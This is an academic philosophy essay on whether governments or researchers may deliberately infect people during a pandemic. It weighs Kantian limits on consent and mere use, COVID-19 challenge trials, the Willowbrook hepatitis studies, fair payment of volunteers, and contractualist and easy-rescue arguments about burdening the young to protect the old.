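Kant's examples of people who misuse themselves are clearer. Someone who kills himself to escape his troubles uses himself merely as a means of keeping his life tolerable until it ends. Kant also condemns as "partial self-murder" giving away or selling a tooth for transplant into someone else's jaw, and undergoing castration to earn an easier living as a singer. He accepts amputating a diseased foot because it preserves the person. Cutting off hair is no crime because hair isn't an organ, although he thinks selling it is "not entirely free from blame".

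By this standard, a man who accepts smallpox to protect himself from a worse case of it looks more like the patient with the diseased foot, while someone who accepts COVID-19 to protect other people looks a little more like the tooth donor. If Kant means that nobody may give up a healthy part of the body to help someone else, he also condemns living kidney donors, which most people today would take as a reason to think he was wrong. In any case, a volunteer who recovers fully from an infection hasn't given up any part of her body.

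A volunteer takes a small risk of dying, but Kant doesn't think that risking one's life is the same as suicide. In his lectures he says that soldiers who die in battle are victims of fate, and that a man who shortens his life by drinking is imprudent but not a suicide. Suicide requires the intention to destroy oneself, which a volunteer who hopes to be well again in two weeks doesn't have. Kant is stricter in one of his drafts on smallpox, where he writes that deliberately putting oneself in harm's way is a breach of duty. But he also leaves open whether it is heroic to sacrifice oneself for the good of mankind, which would be odd if he thought that merely risking one's life for others was clearly wrong.

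Borges applies Kant's ethics to modern vaccine research. Kant thinks people have a duty to help others but considerable freedom in deciding how. According to Borges, that freedom doesn't extend to endangering one's own life, but a well-run study keeps the danger low enough that taking part is a permissible and even virtuous way to help.

*Never Merely as a Means* (Fahmy 2022) develops the idea that consent has limits more fully. Melissa Seymour Fahmy, who defines mere use as a breach of duty, distinguishes duties that a person's consent can cancel from duties that it cannot. If you lend me your car, I don't steal it by driving away. But she thinks some treatment wrongs people even if they agree to it.

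To identify such treatment, she borrows a proposal from the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. If it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself for the sake of some goal, it would also be wrong for me to do it to you for a goal of mine, even if you consent. On a Kantian view, you may not kill yourself as a means to an end you happen to have, because you would destroy the capacity for morality that gives you your dignity. So I may not kill you as a means to such an end either, and if I do, I use you merely as a means even if you fully agree.

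Fahmy distinguishes agreements that are just a bad idea from agreements that don't prevent the other person from wronging you. If you lend a swindler your car to help him cheat someone, you shouldn't have agreed, but he hasn't stolen it or wronged you. If you agree to be someone's slave, he still wrongs you when he treats you as his property. Kleingeld lists both as things people should not consent to, and Fahmy objects that Kleingeld doesn't distinguish them.

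People who reject duties to oneself will not accept this argument, but many of them would accept its conclusion about the transplant case. Even if the healthy young man had agreed to give up his heart and lungs, most of us would still expect the surgeon to refuse. It is much harder to say that about infecting low-risk people who agree to it. Fahmy's test is whether the treatment damages the source of a person's dignity or denies that she is the equal of everyone else and more than a thing. A week of fever doesn't do that, and neither does a one in 4,700 chance of death, if people may take similar chances to climb mountains. So if infecting these volunteers is wrong, the wrong must lie in the purpose or the terms of the arrangement.

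### Volunteers in place of accidents

As early as February 2020, a few people proposed infecting volunteers with the new coronavirus. The best known was the economist Robin Hanson. He thought a small, controlled dose might cause a milder illness, as it had with smallpox, and estimated that this could cut deaths from COVID-19 by a factor of three or more. Volunteers would stay in what he called "hero hotels" until they were no longer infectious.

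Streiffer, Killoren and Chappell (2021), in *The Ethics of Deliberate Exposure to SARS‐CoV‐2 to Induce Immunity*, described how deliberate infection might be done responsibly. Researchers would first develop a way to deliver low, adjustable doses of the virus. They would then recruit a small group of adults, excluding anyone old or ill and preferring people who were likely to catch the virus anyway, such as emergency doctors and grocery workers. These volunteers would help find the safest dose that produced a strong immune response. They would stay in isolation with medical care, and after recovering they could choose to be exposed again to test their immunity. The government would offer infection to large numbers of people only if the illness turned out to be much milder than usual and the immunity lasted.

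The case for such a programme rests on the assumption that a large part of the population will catch the virus before a vaccine arrives. Streiffer and colleagues suppose that half of all Americans, about 160 million people, would have to catch it before the epidemic stopped. The government could still influence which people caught it. If half of the most resilient quarter of the population, 41 million people, volunteered to be infected, up to the same number of more vulnerable people might escape infection.

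A much smaller programme could also help if it targeted the right people. Students could have become immune before they returned to campus in autumn 2020, so that they wouldn't bring the virus to college towns. Staff at Australia's quarantine hotels could also have become immune in advance. An outbreak that probably began in one of these hotels led to hundreds of deaths in Melbourne and a four-month lockdown.

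This plan has one important advantage over the Great Barrington Declaration. The volunteers know when they are infectious and stay away from everyone else, so they don't start new chains of infection. People who went to "COVID parties" in 2020 to catch the virus from each other usually didn't take this precaution. They could accept the risk to themselves, but not on behalf of the people they met afterwards.

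But isolation on this scale would have been a huge undertaking. If 41 million people each spent two weeks in a hotel over a year, they would fill about 1.6 million rooms at any one time. The plan also depends on lasting immunity, as the Declaration does.

If a vaccine arrives early, some volunteers will have caught a virus that they would otherwise have avoided. The calculation for each volunteer is the same as for smallpox. If a controlled dose is a third as deadly as an ordinary infection, it lowers her risk of death only if her chance of catching the virus anyway is above one in three. Streiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of people in New York City would be exposed before the pandemic ended, so volunteering might have been prudent there. It would have been foolish in New Zealand, which had nearly eliminated the virus. If a low dose is no safer than an ordinary infection,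 catching the virus sooner does not by itself lower a volunteer's risk of death, although she may benefit from better timing and earlier treatment.

Streiffer and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on reducing harm. They compare two ways in which half of a population might become infected. In one, all the infections are accidental, and in the other, half of the infected people volunteered. They think the second outcome is better even if the same number of people die, because consent changes the moral character of a harm. A broken nose is morally worse in an assault than in a boxing match. A government has a strong duty to protect citizens from infections they haven't agreed to, but a weaker duty to stop them from taking a well-informed risk for a good cause.

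Consent plausibly matters in this way, but the argument doesn't show that the programme does better by the rule against using people merely as a means, because that depends on what the government would otherwise have done. In case 2, the government regrets the accidental infections and uses nobody. If it replaces some of them with volunteers' infections, it starts using people, though with their agreement. In case 4, the government wants people to catch the virus and has not asked them, so replacing them with volunteers removes the Kantian objection almost completely. The programme is therefore most attractive as an alternative to a policy that was already aiming at immunity through infection.

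One objection is that a doctor who puts the virus into a volunteer's nose has killed her if she dies, while the government has at most let someone die if she catches the virus by accident. Many people think killing is worse. Streiffer and colleagues respond with two cases from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, while Jones, who wants the same inheritance, watches his own cousin drown and does nothing. Jones seems about as bad as Smith, so letting someone die isn't always much better than killing them.

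They also suggest a bolder reply, that consent can make a killing less bad. Some critics accused governments that relaxed restrictions of killing people, or even of mass murder. Suppose they were right that a government kills anyone who dies of an infection it could have prevented but allowed by lifting restrictions. Then the government kills people under both policies, and the question is which killings are worse. If a climber hangs from your rope over a chasm, cutting it to save yourself is less bad if he insists that you do it than if he begs you not to. For the same reason, a policy would be better if more of the people who died under it had agreed to the risk.

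The bolder reply isn't very convincing, because it implies that a government that reopens schools to teach children, and does its best to keep them well, kills every teacher who then dies of the virus. Streiffer and colleagues don't defend the principle behind the reply and only say that some people seem to rely on it. The case for the programme doesn't depend on that principle anyway. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky but sensible operation may have killed her, but if she agreed to the operation, he hasn't necessarily wronged her. The same could be true of a doctor who infects a volunteer.

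Despite these arguments, the three philosophers are uncertain as a group whether such a programme would have been defensible. They mention that it might make people trust health authorities less and so refuse vaccines later. They do conclude that research into the idea was justified early in the pandemic, but that the programme would have been dangerously irresponsible once people could expect a safe vaccine soon.

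### Two infection studies

In 1801 William Motherby, a doctor in Kant's circle, gave smallpox to a boy who had received the new cowpox vaccine, to see if the vaccine worked. *The Liberal Tradition, Kant, and the Pox* (1988) cites this as a sign that Kant's moral authority had little influence even among his friends. It was an early challenge trial, a study in which researchers deliberately infect people under medical control, often to test a vaccine. Challenge trials need far fewer people and much less time than ordinary vaccine trials, which can take thousands of participants and many months because researchers have to wait for people to catch the disease in daily life. Researchers have run challenge trials with influenza, malaria, typhoid and cholera, and by the end of 2020 more than 38,000 people had offered to take part in one for COVID-19.

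In a notorious series of studies that began in the mid-1950s, researchers at Willowbrook State School, a crowded New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, deliberately infected newly admitted children with hepatitis. Some swallowed preparations made from the faeces of infected patients. Many of the children developed liver inflammation or jaundice. The researchers described the illness as mild, but one of the viruses involved was what we now call hepatitis B, which can persist for life. The work helped to show that there were two kinds of hepatitis.

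The researchers argued that hepatitis was so common at Willowbrook that nearly all the children would have caught it anyway, and that they were better off catching it in a special unit with good care. Parents gave written permission. But at one point the school was closed to ordinary admissions while the research unit still had places, so some parents had to choose between the study and caring for a severely disabled child without help.

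The defence resembles the claim that young people would have caught COVID-19 whatever the government did, and it fails for a similar reason, which is that other people controlled whether the children would catch hepatitis. They could have reduced the crowding and filth, or given the children the protective antibodies that the researchers were studying. The children were like the patients whom Quinn's second group of doctors left untreated to watch the disease develop, except that these doctors also infected the children. None of the children could agree to this. Their parents' permission doesn't make up for that when the infection served mainly to produce knowledge for others, whereas parents at a pox party at least act for the sake of their own child.

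The first COVID-19 challenge study, which began in Britain in March 2021, was very different. Researchers put a small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29 who had neither had the disease nor been vaccinated. The volunteers stayed in quarantine at a London hospital for at least two weeks. In 2022 Ben Killingley and colleagues reported that 18 of the 34 people in their main analysis had become infected. Sixteen had mild to moderate symptoms and two had none. Nobody became seriously ill, but most of those infected lost some or all of their sense of smell, and a few took many months to recover it.

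The British volunteers may have suffered about as much as some of the children at Willowbrook, but they were adults who understood the plan and could have declined without losing anything they already had. Under almost every test of mere use, the volunteers therefore belong in case 5 and the children in case 6.

Even the volunteers had limited freedom to withdraw. Research subjects can normally leave a study whenever they like, but someone who changes her mind on the third day of an infection is still infected. She can refuse further tests, but she can't safely go home, because she might infect people who never agreed to the risk. Her initial consent therefore matters more than it would in a study of, say, a new blood pressure pill.

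### What may researchers ask of a volunteer?

The philosopher Hans Jonas found something troubling about experiments on people even when the subjects have agreed. In a 1969 essay, he wrote that the main problem is that an experiment makes a person a thing, something passive for others to act on, rather than that it makes her a means, which happens all the time in social life. A soldier may have less choice than a research subject, but he still acts in a real situation, while the subject only has things done to her. What happens to her matters only as a sample of what might happen to others.

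Jonas thought a subject could overcome this passivity by making the purpose of the research her own, so he didn't conclude that all such research is wrong. He thought researchers should first look for volunteers among those who best understand the work and are most free to refuse, beginning with scientists themselves. The poor, the sick and the dependent should come last, even though they are often the easiest to recruit.

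This standard may be too demanding. A volunteer who takes part for the money and forgets about the study afterwards doesn't seem to have been reduced to a thing. But Jonas's advice points to a problem with choosing people who would probably catch the virus anyway. Jonas would presumably start with the professors who designed the study, whereas Streiffer and colleagues want to recruit grocery workers because infecting them adds less risk. Hausman (2020), in *Challenge Trials*, makes a similar suggestion about workers in meat-packing plants. These people face a high risk largely because they can't do their jobs from home and can't afford to leave them. Selecting them may reduce the additional harm, but it also selects people with few alternatives.

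Hausman assumes that the facts favour challenge trials and looks for a good objection to them. In his example, a trial would save thousands of lives, and the volunteers would face about a 1% chance of going to hospital and a 0.03% or lower chance of death, a risk comparable to that of donating a kidney. If such a trial is still wrong, it must be because of some principle.

One possible rule is that researchers may never expose healthy people to more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of everyday life. Hausman thinks this is a sensible rule of thumb, because deaths in research may destroy public trust, but that it can't be absolute when the benefits are so large. Another possible rule is that doctors may never intentionally harm an innocent person. That would also forbid taking a kidney from a living donor, who loses an organ as a means to someone else's recovery. It is hard to see how a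 defender of double effect could call the donor's loss a side effect, since the recipient needs that very kidney.

Hausman takes a different worry more seriously. It may be reasonable for someone to accept a risk even if it is wrong for a researcher to impose it on her. To show that the two questions differ, he imagines a trial that exposes 100 people to the virus, each with a one in 3,000 chance of dying. If a committee thinks this is too dangerous, the researchers could recruit another 300 people, not expose them to anything, and keep secret who is in which group. Each person who joins now has only a one in 12,000 chance of dying. But the trial is as dangerous as before, because 100 people are still exposed to the virus.

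He then imagines a study of what happens in the body just after death. Researchers recruit 100,000 people and secretly give a few of them a lethal injection. Each volunteer might reasonably accept such a tiny risk for a good enough cause, but the researchers would be killing people for an experiment. So what the researchers may do must depend on the harm they expect to cause, and not only on whether each volunteer was reasonable to accept the risk.

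In the challenge trial, there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 100 people dies. In a mass infection programme, if 41 million volunteers faced the one in 4,700 risk that the Dutch study gives for people aged 20 to 39, about 8,700 would die. If controlled doses cut that risk to a third, about 2,900 would die. Each volunteer might be making the same sort of choice as someone in a challenge trial, but a government that ran the programme would know it would cause thousands of deaths.

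Still, those deaths differ from the ones in Hausman's lethal study, whose researchers need people to die. A mass infection programme would work best if nobody died. If it prevented many more deaths than it caused and the volunteers knew the expected toll, it is hard to see why many acceptable choices should add up to an unacceptable policy. But with a toll that large, the government needs very good evidence, because if it is wrong about immunity, thousands will have died for nothing.

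Hausman concludes that a challenge trial with the benefits and risks he describes would be permissible, though he says he cannot refute people who think it too dangerous to let researchers harm some for the good of others. The British study didn't have the benefits he assumed. It began after regulators had approved the first vaccines, and it tested none. Researchers learned useful things about the early course of infection, but it would be hard to argue that the study saved thousands of lives. It was acceptable mostly because the risks to its volunteers were so low.

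In *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?* (2024), Travis Quigley, who volunteered for a COVID-19 challenge trial, argues for far fewer limits. Quigley starts from the idea that a free choice to help others needs no special permission. If the expected benefits outweigh the costs and the volunteer understands the risks, anyone who wants to stop her has to give a reason. Protecting her from her own generosity is paternalism, which Quigley thinks is particularly hard to justify here because her choice is informed and serves a purpose.

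Quigley then considers a test proposed by the bioethicist Alex London, which compares the risks of research with risks that society accepts elsewhere. London's examples are volunteer firefighters and paramedics. Quigley asks why soldiers shouldn't count too, since countries let people enlist during a war and honour those who take the greatest risks. Soldiers' pay doesn't weaken the comparison, because if money can tempt people into danger, an unpaid volunteer's choice should worry us less. Societies also let people climb cliffs without ropes for fun, and it would be bizarre to allow a risk taken for a thrill but forbid the same risk taken to save lives. By this reasoning, there is essentially no fixed limit on how much risk a volunteer may accept, as long as the expected good justifies it.

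The argument works well against committees that reject moderate risks on instinct, but it is weaker at the extremes. The comparison could lead us to be stricter with armies instead of more relaxed about research, especially where recruits are young and have few other prospects. Also, Quigley is mainly answering people who want to protect volunteers from themselves, while Hausman worries about what researchers may do to others. A researcher who declines to infect someone hasn't interfered with her freedom. Quigley replies that doctors have a general reason to promote public health, so if they refuse a willing volunteer for her own sake, the refusal is still paternalistic. But doctors may refuse simply because they are unwilling to kill anyone.

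The disagreement is clear in the case of the healthy man who agrees to give up all his organs. His death would save five people and he has chosen it freely, so Quigley's reasoning seems to leave no objection. On Fahmy's account, the surgeon might still use him merely as a means. People who share Fahmy's reaction must limit what consent can permit, even if they can't say exactly where the limit lies. But they can allow challenge trials and low-dose infection of the young, because neither requires a volunteer to die, and very few will.

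### Agreement on unfair terms

A volunteer can also agree to a risk that is acceptable in itself and still have grounds for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who can't afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She knows what he wants and why. He doesn't threaten her, since she will be no worse off if she refuses. She accepts, but many people still think that he uses her merely as a means.

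One explanation is that nobody can validly agree to be a slave. On Fahmy's account, the man wrongs the woman by treating her as property, no matter what she has signed. If that is the whole explanation, the case has little bearing on infecting volunteers, since they don't become anyone's property. The other explanation is that he takes unfair advantage of her. He could easily have paid for the schools in exchange for ordinary work, and he asks for her freedom only because she is desperate enough to give it. Medical researchers could also take unfair advantage of volunteers in this way.

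Suppose a company runs a study that pays people to catch a virus, and offers $500 to a cleaner who is behind on her rent but $5,000 to a well-off student. Both understand the risks and are glad to have the money. The company doesn't coerce the cleaner, and forbidding the deal would leave her poorer. But it pays her less only because she needs the money more, so her complaint is much like the mother's. The remedy would be to pay her properly rather than turn her away.

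Bioethicists often have the opposite worry, that too much money will tempt people to ignore the risks. They call this undue inducement. Quigley points out that if fairness requires high pay for a dangerous study and high pay makes consent invalid, then poor people can never take part, however much they want to. Olivia Grimwade, Julian Savulescu and others surveyed members of the British public and professionals involved in challenge trials. According to Borges, most respondents thought pay should rise with the risk, although some professionals worried about volunteers' autonomy. Grimwade and colleagues compare the money to the extra wages people get for dangerous jobs. Borges accepts the comparison, but thinks severe poverty may amount to indirect coercion, and suggests that Kant might have added it to his list of hard questions.

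In interviews, volunteers in a malaria infection study in Kenya said the payment was a major reason for joining, along with free health checks and the wish to help with research. Mixed motives don't make consent invalid. A nurse may work both for the salary and to help people, and her hospital doesn't use her merely as a means by paying her. It matters more whether the volunteers could have said no and whether the researchers offered decent terms to people who badly needed the money. If people join for the free health checks because they have no other way to see a doctor, researchers should be especially careful about how much they ask in return.

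Misunderstanding is a simpler problem. Some people join studies because they believe the treatment will help them, even after researchers have told them it probably won't. In a vaccine study, they may think they will be safe from the disease. Someone who agrees to infection on that basis hasn't agreed to what will actually happen to her. Quigley thinks a careful enough explanation can deal with this, and that it would be wrong to assume every volunteer is confused. Researchers could ask volunteers to explain the plan in their own words, and turn away those who can't.

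Uncertainty about the risks is different from misunderstanding them. In early 2020, nobody could have told a volunteer how likely she was to be ill a year later. Some bioethicists concluded that informed consent was impossible. Quigley replies that people can know that a risk is uncertain and accept it anyway, as the first astronauts did. That seems right, as long as researchers admit how little they know. If they tell a volunteer that the virus is harmless for people her age when nobody has checked for lasting effects, they have misled her about the risk she is accepting.

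A government can affect the terms on which people volunteer in ways that a research team cannot. Streiffer and colleagues mention that volunteers who recover might receive an immunity certificate, exempting them from restrictions on work and travel. For someone who has spent months at home without wages, that could be worth more than any payment. If the restrictions exist to stop the virus spreading, it makes sense to lift them for people who can't spread it, and nobody has a complaint just because this makes volunteering more attractive. But suppose too few people volunteer, so officials keep the restrictions in place a month longer than necessary. Volunteers still sign the same form and understand the same risks, but the officials are now making their lives worse to get them to agree to be infected.

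## May a government impose the risk, as it does with vaccination and lockdown?

Governments routinely expose people to risks without asking each of them. They permit road traffic, license factories and put fluoride in drinking water. John (2020), in *The Ethics of Lockdown*, points out that a patient can normally refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of clean air or safety regulations. Consent therefore can't justify public health measures as it justifies surgery. A minister could defend case 4 in the same way, arguing that if fluoride and lockdowns don't need each person's agreement, neither does infecting people with a virus. Whether this argument works depends on what replaces individual consent and on how similar an infection policy is to the measures people already accept.

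### Sending citizens into danger

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant asks a similar question about what right a state has to send its subjects to war. He argues that the state may order a citizen into danger only if the citizen has freely assented, through his representatives, both to waging war in general and to each particular declaration of war. His reason is that a citizen is also a lawmaker, whom the state must treat "not just as means, but also as an end in itself". Kant therefore rejects an argument that treats subjects as the ruler's property. A farmer may use up his potatoes and kill his chickens because there would be far fewer of them without his work, but a ruler may not lead citizens into war as he would take them on a hunt just because they owe their numbers to his government.

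Kant uses the language of the Formula of Humanity here, but he doesn't require each soldier to consent. A conscript whose representative voted against the war may still have to go. Ripstein (2009) explains in *Force and Freedom* that a vote can matter so much on Kant's view because the people can speak and act together only through institutions, which gives a legislature a moral power that no private citizen has. Helga Varden similarly rejects the assumption that Kantian legitimacy must rest on either a ruler's absolute authority or everyone's agreement.

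An openly debated infection policy might meet this standard. Since Kant requires assent to each war, parliament would have to vote on the policy itself, not just on general emergency powers. Ministers would have to tell parliament that they wanted low-risk people to catch the virus, and how many they expected to die. No secret version of case 4 could meet the standard. In March 2020 British ministers denied that they were seeking herd immunity, so Parliament had no such policy to vote on.

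An honest vote could still be unfair to people who have no part in it. In the Dutch modelling, children aged 6 to 12 are the first to face extra infections. They can't vote, and many of the adults who can would benefit from the children's immunity. Kant is little help with this problem, because he denied the vote to women, servants and apprentices. But in a 1793 essay he says that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. By this test, they could agree to a heavy war tax that falls on everyone in proportion, but not to one that burdens some landowners and spares others of the same class.

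Age is a less arbitrary basis for a burden than that. The government would select young people because they are more likely to survive infection, much as armies select them because they are fit. An infection policy could therefore pass the test, provided the government couldn't reasonably have spread the burden more evenly.

It also matters whether the people put at risk share the threat. Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) condemns states that hire out their troops to another state to fight an enemy the two don't share, because this treats their subjects as objects "to be used and used up at will". Students who catch a virus to protect older people in their own country aren't quite in that position, because they belong to the same state, they face the same epidemic, and most of them will be old one day. A government that infected its students to protect a richer neighbouring country would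 be much closer to what Kant condemns.

The comparison with war has serious weaknesses, however. Many people think conscription is wrong, at least when the country isn't in mortal danger. And if the comparison could justify a one in 4,700 risk of death, it could also justify much larger risks, since soldiers often face them. Kant's standard covers how a government should decide, but it provides almost no guidance on how much danger is too much.

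### Vaccine mandates and independence

Van Dijk and Bernstein (2025) argue in *Kantian political philosophy, coercion, and public health* that the rule against using people merely as a means is the wrong place to start. They say that writers on public health take the rule from personal ethics and apply it to governments, although Kantians judge public policies by another standard. Kant's remark about citizens suggests that personal ethics and the standard for public policy aren't so separate, since he uses the rule when discussing war. But he uses it there to require a vote, not individual consent, so van Dijk and Bernstein are right that something changes when the state acts.

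Their own standard is freedom as independence from other people's choices, an idea Kleingeld also draws on. You can take away someone's independence by making her serve your purposes, for instance with threats or lies, or by injuring her so that she can no longer pursue her own. Force is legitimate when it removes such interference. For example, a kidnapping victim may fight her way out, even though this restricts the kidnapper.

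From this they develop four arguments for vaccine mandates, by which they mean rules that bar people who refuse a vaccine from certain places or services. They assume a dangerous disease, such as measles or polio, and an effective vaccine.

The first argument is that the government may keep public places safe. It may restrict heavy vehicles such as tanks if they leave potholes that make the roads dangerous. It may similarly stop people who refuse vaccines from making schools and playgrounds dangerous for those whom a vaccine can't protect. The second is that vaccine refusal makes vulnerable people dependent on other people's choices. Someone whose land is surrounded by his neighbour's can visit a friend only with the neighbour's permission, and this is a problem even if the neighbour always says yes. A vulnerable person surrounded by vaccine refusers is in a similar position. The third is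 that people who can't safely go out come to depend on others for their groceries, much as a poor person without state support depends on charity.

Their last argument is a reply to people who say "my body, my choice". Rights over one's own body have no exact limits until a public authority sets them. It isn't obvious, for example, how close a stranger's fist must come before you may hit him in self-defence. So people who refuse a vaccine can't simply assume that their rights allow them to expose others to infection.

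van Dijk and Bernstein don't discuss deliberate infection, but a defender of case 4 could try to borrow their reasoning. Immunity among the young, he might say, would also let vulnerable people go back to the shops. The trouble is what happens first. While the virus spreads, the policy fills those shops with infectious people. Under the Great Barrington Declaration, retired people would have had their groceries delivered, which is close to the dependence that the third argument condemns. They would have had their freedom back only later, and only if the immunity lasted.

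A student who hasn't had the virus also differs from someone who refuses a vaccine. She hasn't turned down a safe way of protecting others, and she can't infect anyone until she catches the virus herself. Infecting her therefore doesn't remove an interference with anyone's freedom, and it interferes with hers, because injury is one of the two basic forms of interference. The objection applies even if the injury is small. Van Dijk and Bernstein hold that trespassing on someone's land is wrong even if it does no damage, and people's rights over their bodies are presumably at least as strong as their rights over their land.

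The argument that a legislature may settle the limits of bodily rights doesn't help much either. A vaccine mandate settles those limits in favour of vulnerable people's right not to be infected, whereas a government that decided students have no right against infection would be denying them that same right. Van Dijk and Bernstein also say that the argument alone doesn't justify a mandate.

A comparison with taxes is more promising. On their account, the state may make people contribute to things that everyone's freedom depends on, such as public roads, even if some get back less than they put in. If herd immunity were one of these things and infection were the only way to get it, young people might have a duty to accept a share of the infections. But people can still run their own lives after paying taxes, whereas infection kills 214 people in the million-infection example. Vaccines very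 occasionally kill people too, so whether the comparison holds depends on how much risk the state may impose.

Cannon (2024), in *Public Health as if People Mattered*, is much more suspicious of government. He regards passing on a dangerous pathogen without consent as an inherently violent act, and holds that public health measures are legitimate only to the extent that they minimize violence. Taken literally, this view might permit case 4, even though it seems to condemn it. Even at its worst, the Dutch researchers' plan for COVID-19 prevented more infections than it caused, so if every infection without consent is a violent act, the plan would reduce the total number of violent acts. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a moral constraint on what the government itself may do, in addition to the goal of reducing violence.

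### Could a young person reasonably object?

Under T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, an action is right only if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject would permit it, whether or not people actually consent. People object on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints don't together outweigh one person's large complaint. In Scanlon's best-known example, a television engineer's arm is trapped in the equipment broadcasting the World Cup final. He should be freed at once, even if this interrupts the match for fifteen minutes and a billion people are watching.

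Contractualists can apply this to lockdowns. In an epidemic, almost anyone might infect anyone else, so they can see a lockdown of the whole population as self-defence. Each group can then argue for its own release. Children have a strong case, because they lose a lot of education and gain little protection. If nobody else has a stronger complaint about the added risk, the schools should open. This argument would justify the reopening in case 2 without depending on any child falling ill.

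Case 4 is harder to justify in this way. A child who objects to missing school would be satisfied by a school with masks and open windows. If the government leaves out these precautions so that the virus will spread, she bears an extra risk that does nothing for her education. She can object to that risk, but whether her objection is reasonable also depends on what other people would lose if the government took the precautions.

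In the million-infection example, if the benefit is spread over a million older people, the policy lowers each one's risk of death by about one in 340, while each young person bears a risk of one in 4,700. Each older person's complaint against abandoning the policy is then almost fourteen times as strong as each young person's complaint against keeping it. But if the same benefit is spread over 20 million older people, each one's risk falls by only about one in 6,800. Each young person then has the stronger complaint, even though the policy saves exactly as many lives.

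It seems odd that this makes such a difference. Some contractualists therefore add together complaints of similar size, though they still ignore trivial ones. On this version, the complaints of 20 million people who would each lose a one in 6,800 chance of survival could outweigh those of a million people who each face a one in 4,700 chance of death. If the protection works and there is no safer way to provide it, a young person probably can't reject the policy just because of the risk.

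That conclusion depends on judging complaints before anyone knows who will die. At that point, it seems much worse to impose a one in ten risk of death on each of ten people than a one in a million risk on each of a million people, although one death is expected either way. After the death, somebody has lost his life in both cases. Judging complaints in advance helps explain why people may drive cars. But it also seems to permit Hausman's study with the secret lethal injections, so it must also matter what the researchers, or the government, do to the people who die.

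The few who die may also have a complaint about how the government calculated their risk. John imagines someone called Jim, whose risk from COVID-19 is low if we class him as a person under 20, higher if we class him as a man, and higher still if we class him as someone with a weak immune system. Jim may have no true risk apart from the groups to which he belongs. Someone also has to define the group "low-risk people". If a student dies because of an unnoticed heart condition, her parents can say that one in 4,700 was an average and that no official checked whether it applied to her.

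If a government adopts such a policy at all, it should screen people beforehand, excuse those with known conditions and compensate the families of those who die. But the student's parents could accept that everyone in her age group had the same chance beforehand and still think that the government owed her more than that.

A government also owes people an honest explanation. John distinguishes policies that benefit everyone, as fluoride arguably does, from policies that leave some people worse off for the sake of others. He compares two patients who wake up with a kidney missing. A doctor removed one patient's kidney to save that patient's life, and the other's to save a stranger. Britain's "stay home" campaign presented lockdown as good for everyone, and John thinks this was like telling the second patient that the operation was for her own benefit. A government that told healthy students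 to catch COVID-19 for their own good would be misleading them in the same way.

John admits that it can be hard to say what is good for someone. His children had little to fear from the virus, but they didn't want other people to suffer. If their interests include other people's health, lockdown may have been good for them. Similarly, a student who is devoted to her grandmother might gain something from becoming immune, but a government can't assume that every student's affections make up for the risk.

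### How much is a small sacrifice?

The usual illustration of a duty of easy rescue is Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. If you can save the child by getting your clothes muddy, you ought to do it. In *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic*, Savulescu (2023) extends this duty to groups. If people could together provide a large benefit to someone with only a small sacrifice from each of them, they ought to do so. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of people each have a pint of water. If they pour their water into a shared cart for the men, each pint makes almost no difference to any one man, but together the pints relieve everyone's thirst.

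Herd immunity has this structure, whether it comes from vaccines or infection. Immunity in a million people may save thousands of lives, even though each person's immunity hardly matters on its own.

Savulescu also argues that, whatever theory of justice a government follows, there must be a limit on the expected harm it imposes on one person to help another. By utilitarian reasoning, a young person should accept a 10% chance of dying if this would remove a 15% chance of death from an old person, which Savulescu thinks demands too much. He argues that a plausible limit is the burden of an easy rescue. He doubts that lockdown, or even vaccination, was an easy rescue for the young during COVID-19, since they gained so little.

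His figures make it unclear whether this rules out infecting them. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 killed about four in 100,000 infected people aged 20 to 24, and notes that Americans run a greater risk of being killed on the road each year. At that rate, a million infections would kill 40 people instead of 214. Many students might prefer a week of fever and a one in 25,000 chance of death to a year of restrictions. If so, a limit that forbids locking them down might allow the government to infect them.

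Another part of his argument has the same awkward result. Suppose some of the people in the desert have two pints of water and others have five. Savulescu thinks those with five should give. He compares them to older people, for whom vaccination is less of a burden overall because it protects them more. But with infection, the young have five pints, because the virus is so much less dangerous to them. His reasoning might therefore exempt young people from vaccination but select them for infection.

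Savulescu doesn't propose that governments impose the risk, and there are good reasons to resist the idea. One is that people need to know roughly how risky a rescue is before they can call it easy. Someone who wades into a pond can see how deep it is, but in early 2020 people could only guess at the risk of lasting illness.

A duty to help doesn't automatically entitle anyone else to force you. If you hesitate to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, a passer-by may criticise you, but it is less clear that he may push you in. Savulescu claims only that if governments may impose harm on some people for the sake of others, they are most justified in doing so when it conforms to this duty. He also accepts that much larger burdens could be justified if a disease were as deadly as Ebola. His limit therefore rises with the danger, so it protects young people less in the epidemics where a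 government would be most tempted to use them.

### Vaccinating the young for the old

In June 2020, six months before Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine, Giubilini, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) argued in *COVID-19 vaccine* that it could be right to vaccinate children next after essential workers if the vaccine worked better in children and vaccinating them gave older people the best protection.

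Influenza also kills mainly the old. *Influenza Vaccination Strategies Should Target Children* (Bambery, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch trial in which the vaccine halved cases among people over 60 but was only 23% effective among those over 70. Children respond better to the vaccine and spread more of the virus. Models suggest that vaccinating 20% of schoolchildren can reduce adult deaths more than vaccinating 90% of people over 65. Japan vaccinated its schoolchildren from 1977 to 1987, and researchers later estimated that this prevented at least 37,000 deaths a year, mostly among the elderly.

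Bambery and colleagues answer the Kantian objection by arguing that a vaccinated child benefits too. By their estimate, influenza killed more than one in a million healthy, unvaccinated American children in the winter of 2012–13, while the vaccine kills fewer than one in 25 million. So even a strict Kantian who forbids harming one person's interests for the sake of another's has no reason to object.

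This is a good answer for small children, though an incomplete one. You can use an adult merely as a means and still leave her better off, for example by tricking her into an investment that happens to make money. Her gain doesn't make up for the choice you took from her. But a four-year-old can't make such choices, and her parents normally decide based on what is good for her. If the vaccine is good for her, it is hard to see what more anyone could ask on her behalf.

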